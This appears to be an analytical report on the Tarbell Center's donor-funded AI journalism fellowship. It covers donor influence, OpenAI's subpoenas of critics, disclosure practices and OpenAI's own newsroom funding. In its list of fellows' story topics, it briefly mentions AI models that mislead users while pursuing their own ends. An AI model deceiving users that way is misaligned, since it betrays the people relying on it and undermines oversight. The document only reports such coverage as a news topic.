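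On 24 September 2026, however, Tarbell returned all $28,650 it had received through Manifund, including the donations from Hobbhahn and Abramovitch, because Manifund had decided to hire Caroline Ellison. Ellison had run Alameda Research, the trading firm at the centre of the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and had pleaded guilty to her part in it. Trace still counts the returned money, about 0.1% of the total. Tarbell could easily afford to give up that amount, but giving up Coefficient's money would mean cancelling most of its plans.

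## Does money from AI safety donors compromise the reporting?

In October 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. One of them was the Future of Life Institute, a Tarbell donor. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who was paying the reporter, and NBC added a disclosure to the story. Tani made the complaint public that December.

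OpenAI had been sending its critics subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence. The subpoenas attracted wide attention on 10 October, when Nathan Calvin accused the company of intimidation in a viral thread on X (Fortune, 2025). Calvin is general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees that had supported SB 53, California's AI transparency law. OpenAI had served separate subpoenas on Encode and Calvin in early August, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). Recipients told reporters that OpenAI wanted their private messages about the law and information about their funders, especially Elon Musk, The Decoder wrote.

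OpenAI did not deny serving the subpoenas, so the two sides disagreed mainly about its motive. OpenAI said the subpoenas were part of its court case against Musk and that it wanted to preserve evidence. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, played them down as routine fact-finding.

By Tani's account, OpenAI objected only to the funding, not to NBC's reporting, and declined to discuss the complaint with him. So there is no sign that Tarbell's money led NBC to publish anything false. The story was also an obvious one to cover, since *Fortune* and *Puck* both wrote about the subpoenas within days of Calvin's thread.

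OpenAI still had a reasonable point about disclosure. Readers could fairly expect to know that the Future of Life Institute, one of the story's apparent victims, had given money to the organisation that paid the reporter, even though that money was for reporting grants and not for fellows.

### Do donors control the coverage?

Crosson told Tani that Tarbell kept "a strict firewall" between its funding and what fellows write. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's director of communications, said the foundation had "no involvement in coverage decisions". People at host companies told Tani that their own editors were in charge, but they would not discuss the arrangement on the record. An executive at an outlet that had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward".

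All of these people have some interest in defending the fellowship. Bajekal is also a former executive editor of *TIME*, which has taken more Tarbell fellows than most newsrooms. But editors would probably notice if an outside organisation tried to change their stories, and Tarbell's critics have not produced an example of Tarbell doing so. Dossier's article *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, which calls Tarbell an influence operation, concedes that no public memo shows Tarbell giving reporters orders.

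Tarbell's rule is also common. Report for America, which places reporters in local newsrooms, leaves all publishing decisions to those newsrooms and gives donors no influence over content, according to Report Local's *Funding Guidelines*. In its principles for nonprofit news, the American Press Institute tells newsrooms to keep editorial control and never let funders review stories before publication or dictate their conclusions.

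Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Tarbell's work, was an early investor in Anthropic. By September 2026 critics were focusing on such ties, as Crozier (2026) did in the *Washington Examiner* article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. If Moskovitz's investment affected the fellows' work, they would probably be easier on Anthropic than on OpenAI. Tani found that they had published stories critical of both companies, which is evidence against such a bias, but he did not say how many there were of each.

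A firewall cannot remove every incentive to protect donors. A fellow may hope that Tarbell will pay for a second year, and an editor may hope for another free reporter or a project grant. Either might avoid a story that would embarrass Tarbell's donors, even if nobody asks them to.

Tarbell gets about 89% of its money from Coefficient, and NYU Ethics and Journalism's *Ethically Navigating Editorial Relationships with Newsroom Donors* warns that conflicts can be especially difficult when there is a single large donor. Sharene Azmi of the Institute for Nonprofit News told CJR, a magazine about the press, that the worry about donors was overblown and that people once had the same fear about advertisers, but a newspaper with hundreds of advertisers can risk annoying one of them. The host newsrooms are in a safer position than Tarbell. Bloomberg could easily do without a Tarbell fellow, though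 a small newsletter might find it harder.

### Do selection and free labour tilt the coverage?

Tarbell could also influence coverage without interfering in any story. It chooses which reporters to pay, and a newsroom that gets one for free will probably publish more about AI. If Tarbell tends to choose people who worry about AI, some of the extra stories will reflect their concern.

The Washington Examiner tried to show this by reviewing articles by the 2025 cohort. It found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics and that many of the fellows' angles were popular with AI safety advocates. Its examples included chatbots that could encourage self-harm or eating disorders, data security, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models, the energy use of data centres, and models that mislead users while pursuing their own ends.

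The Examiner did not say how many articles it had read, how many fell under each topic or how it decided that an article was negative. It also did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters, so the review cannot show that Tarbell made any difference to their coverage. Safety and regulation were major AI stories in 2025, so any group of AI reporters would have written about them often.

The examples are also weak evidence of effective altruist influence. Only the last, about models that mislead their users, is close to the loss of control that worries Tarbell's donors most. Critics of AI with no connection to effective altruism have complained about cheating, bias and energy use for years.

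The Examiner acknowledged that a handful of the stories were positive. The fellow at the *South China Morning Post*, for instance, wrote about a Chinese technology firm that said AI had made its research more efficient. A few days later, the same fellow covered a study suggesting that flattery from AI models could harm mental health. The Examiner noted that negative headlines attract more readers, which gives every newsroom a reason to run them regardless of who pays the reporter.

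A better study would compare AI stories by fellows with stories by their colleagues at the same outlets in the same months. People would classify the topic, tone and experts quoted without seeing the bylines. A difference might still only mean that editors give fellows certain assignments. Comparing an outlet's AI coverage before and after a fellow arrived would help show whether the free reporter had changed its overall mix of stories.

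The evidence about how Tarbell chose the fellows is better. Tarbell says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", according to the Examiner. But its call for applicants to the 2025 cohort, the cohort the Examiner reviewed, described the ideal applicant as someone concerned about the risks of advanced AI. Tarbell probably could not have looked for that concern while ignoring ideology completely. Host newsrooms also interview candidates and can turn down anyone who seems like an activist, but they choose from people Tarbell has already picked.

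Dossier makes a similar argument about Tarbell's reporting grants. A panel scores the applications and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree, so Tarbell has a say in which stories get written even if it never sees a draft. That is true of every organisation that gives grants to journalists. The subjects that Tarbell asks for matter more. *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) listed six for the summer round, and none was medicine or science, so a reporter who wanted to write about either would have had to present the story as an explainer. Tarbell did include AI's potential benefits among the priorities for its $10 million newsroom fund that October.

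Dossier's headline average of more than $7,600 per article is less useful. Dossier attributes it to Tarbell's "own public accounting" but shows no calculation. The figure appears to cover the reporting grants, not the fellowship, and is plausible because those grants range from $1,000 to $20,000. At that average, the roughly $400,000 that Tarbell had given out, according to Abu-Fadel, would pay for about 53 stories. Some of the money can go to travel and other costs rather than to the journalist. A reporter on $90,000 a year earns about $7,500 a month, so the average grant is reasonable for an investigation that takes several weeks but generous for a short article.

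Other funders of AI journalism have their own views. In September 2026 the Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* announced up to $25,000 each for nine journalists. In the same post the center accused Big Tech of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". A reporter who wants to investigate government surveillance might do better with the Pulitzer Center, while one who wants to write about AI causing a catastrophe would probably do better with Tarbell. The field is healthier if reporters can choose between funders who disagree, but this does not make any one funder neutral.

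### What Tarbell tells effective altruists

In its public mission statement, as Tani quotes it, Tarbell promises journalism that "demystifies the debates" about AI and holds companies to account. Few editors would object to either aim. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Tarbell has also described journalism as a way to affect policy.

According to the Tarbell Fellowship call for 2024, fellows would "focus the collective conversation on the most important risks from AI" and "drive engagement with specific policy proposals & safety standards". The 2026 call left out safety standards but kept the phrase about policy proposals. Applications closed on 7 January 2026, a month after Tani's article, so Tarbell was probably still recruiting with that phrase while Crosson was defending its independence.

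The phrase could describe ordinary political journalism, since a reporter who explains a bill clearly will get more people to engage with it, including its opponents. But a reader who already wants AI regulation could easily take the phrase to mean winning support for particular bills. To its credit, Tarbell also asked in the 2024 call for fellows who wanted to find out the truth "even when it conflicts with prior beliefs". There is no evidence that Tarbell tells fellows to promote any policy once they start, but host editors should know how it has advertised the job.

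The most candid insider account of Tarbell seems to be *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell* (sawyer, 2025), a forum post by Sawyer Bernath, Tarbell's operations director. Crosson requested the post but did not review it. Bernath argued that careful reporting gives people with very different politics a common set of basic facts, and wanted effective altruists to appreciate this and "leverage it for doing good in the world". The post also advertised a job leading the fellowship, whose community of journalists would "shape how the world understands transformative AI".

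Yet Bernath insisted that Tarbell was not an advocacy organisation. It often paid for reporting that its staff disagreed with or did not consider the most important, and Bernath advised anyone who disliked "enforced neutrality on contentious topics" not to work there. Another new employee argued in *The Case for Journalism on AI*, written in a personal capacity, that many people did not realise how fast AI was developing and that public debate lagged far behind, which someone can believe without wanting reporters to take a side.

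Bernath came to Tarbell from effective altruism, found that its culture and journalism's emphasised different values, though they did not exactly conflict, and was still looking for a personal middle ground. An effective altruist choosing between two stories would ask which was likely to do more good, whereas an editor would usually ask which was newer, better supported and more interesting. They would agree about an investigation into a company that had broken its safety promises, but might disagree about a well-sourced story that made a promising safety bill look foolish, which an independent newsroom has to be willing to publish.

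*Transformer*, Tarbell's own publication, makes the centre's position harder to explain. In a column on 9 November 2026, its editor called for Jensen Huang to resign as chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article from the American site ZeroHedge. Tarbell's fellows had no part in the column, but people at Nvidia might reasonably doubt the impartiality of the next Tarbell fellow who asks them for comment.

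### Are readers told?

NYU Ethics and Journalism recommends that a donor-funded news organisation disclose this funding at the bottom of every article, with a summary of its independence policy or a link to it. Tarbell publicly names its donors and gives a range for the size of their gifts, but a person reading a news story is unlikely to look this up.

Practice has varied, even among the few cases that have attracted attention.

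| Article | Financial tie | What readers learned |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News on OpenAI and its critics, October 2025 | Tarbell paid the reporter, and the Future of Life Institute helps to fund Tarbell | NBC added the connection after OpenAI complained |
| Jasmine Sun on data centres, August 2026 | A Tarbell grant | The article disclosed the grant, according to Crosson |
| Sun's *New York Times* essay on Anthropic's staff, November 2026 | $50,000 from the Omidyar Network, which owns Anthropic shares | The essay did not mention it |
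| Axios on OpenAI's support for local news | OpenAI licenses Axios's archive and helps to fund its local expansion | Axios described the deal at the end and said it had editorial independence |

凤凰网, which reported Sun's case, found no direct evidence that investors had influenced her essay. The money at issue came mainly from the Omidyar Network, and Crosson said Tarbell had not funded the essay. But the case also raises a problem for Tarbell's alumni, because a grant or fellowship may help a reporter's career for years, and it is not obvious when they can stop disclosing it.

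Tarbell's grantees end their stories with a line disclosing its support. Dossier opens by quoting that line, yet complains that readers have "no way of knowing" that donors paid for a story. It argues more convincingly that few readers know what the Tarbell Center is. NBC's note was more informative because it named the donor involved in the story.

In November 2026 the Poynter Institute, a journalism school and research centre in Florida, released a toolkit on conflicts of interest, with a model policy that funders can adapt. Editor & Publisher's *Poynter releases new conflict of interest guidelines for journalism funders* explains that foundations' donors, staff and board members often have close ties to organisations covered by the newsrooms the foundations support. Poynter warns that these ties can damage trust if funders have no clear policy for them, though it does not consider the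 ties wrong in themselves.

Tarbell has at least two ties of this type, through the Future of Life Institute and Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic. A policy that covered only stories naming a donor would have applied to the first but would usually miss the second, because bad news for OpenAI could be good for Anthropic's investors even if the story doesn't mention Anthropic. The recent grant to NPR's Power and Influence team adds another difficulty, because Tarbell's largest donors spend a lot of money trying to influence AI policy. NPR will need to cover them as it would any other interest group and disclose the grant when it does.

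Tani does not think disclosure is enough. He wrote that, with trust in the media at a record low, editors "may want to think twice" about reporters paid by an outside organisation with an ideological point of view. It is unclear whether Semafor's own short-lived Tarbell fellowship affected his opinion. He also noted that news companies had already relaxed their rules in other ways, for example by taking a cut of sales of products they recommend. When he asked a leading expert on ethics in nonprofit media about the fellowship, the expert declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

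Tani's advice is sensible for an outlet that can afford its own AI reporter. If an outlet without that budget turns down a fellow, it may have nobody to cover AI properly, and its readers would then depend more on what AI companies tell them.

### OpenAI funds journalism too

OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company's legal effort against its critics was meant to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. OpenAI has itself created some potential conflicts of interest by giving money to news organisations that cover it.

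In 2023 OpenAI gave the American Journalism Project, which supports nonprofit local newsrooms, $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits for its software. It has since promised another $5 million in cash and $3 million in credits over two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*. In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft each gave $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in credits to an AI programme at the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, ProPublica reported when it joined the programme. OpenAI's contributions to the two organisations total $23 million, almost exactly what Coefficient has given Tarbell, although nearly half of OpenAI's total is credits.

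This money mostly pays for engineers and AI tools. ProPublica, for example, planned to hire an engineer for two years to explore using AI to sort tips from the public. So OpenAI, unlike Tarbell, does not help choose reporters on the AI beat. But OpenAI is one of the main subjects of AI coverage, so its conflict of interest is more direct than that of most Tarbell donors. A newsroom that has built its tip line or fundraising around OpenAI's products may also find those products harder to give up than a reporter on a nine-month placement.

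OpenAI also hopes that its funding will affect what people think about AI. Tom Rubin, its chief of intellectual property and content, told Axios that the company was committed to these partnerships because they "demonstrate that the technology can benefit society". Some newsrooms receive support from both OpenAI and Tarbell. The *Seattle Times* is in the Lenfest programme and is also a Tarbell partner, so its editors may have to disclose OpenAI's support in some stories about AI and Tarbell's in others.
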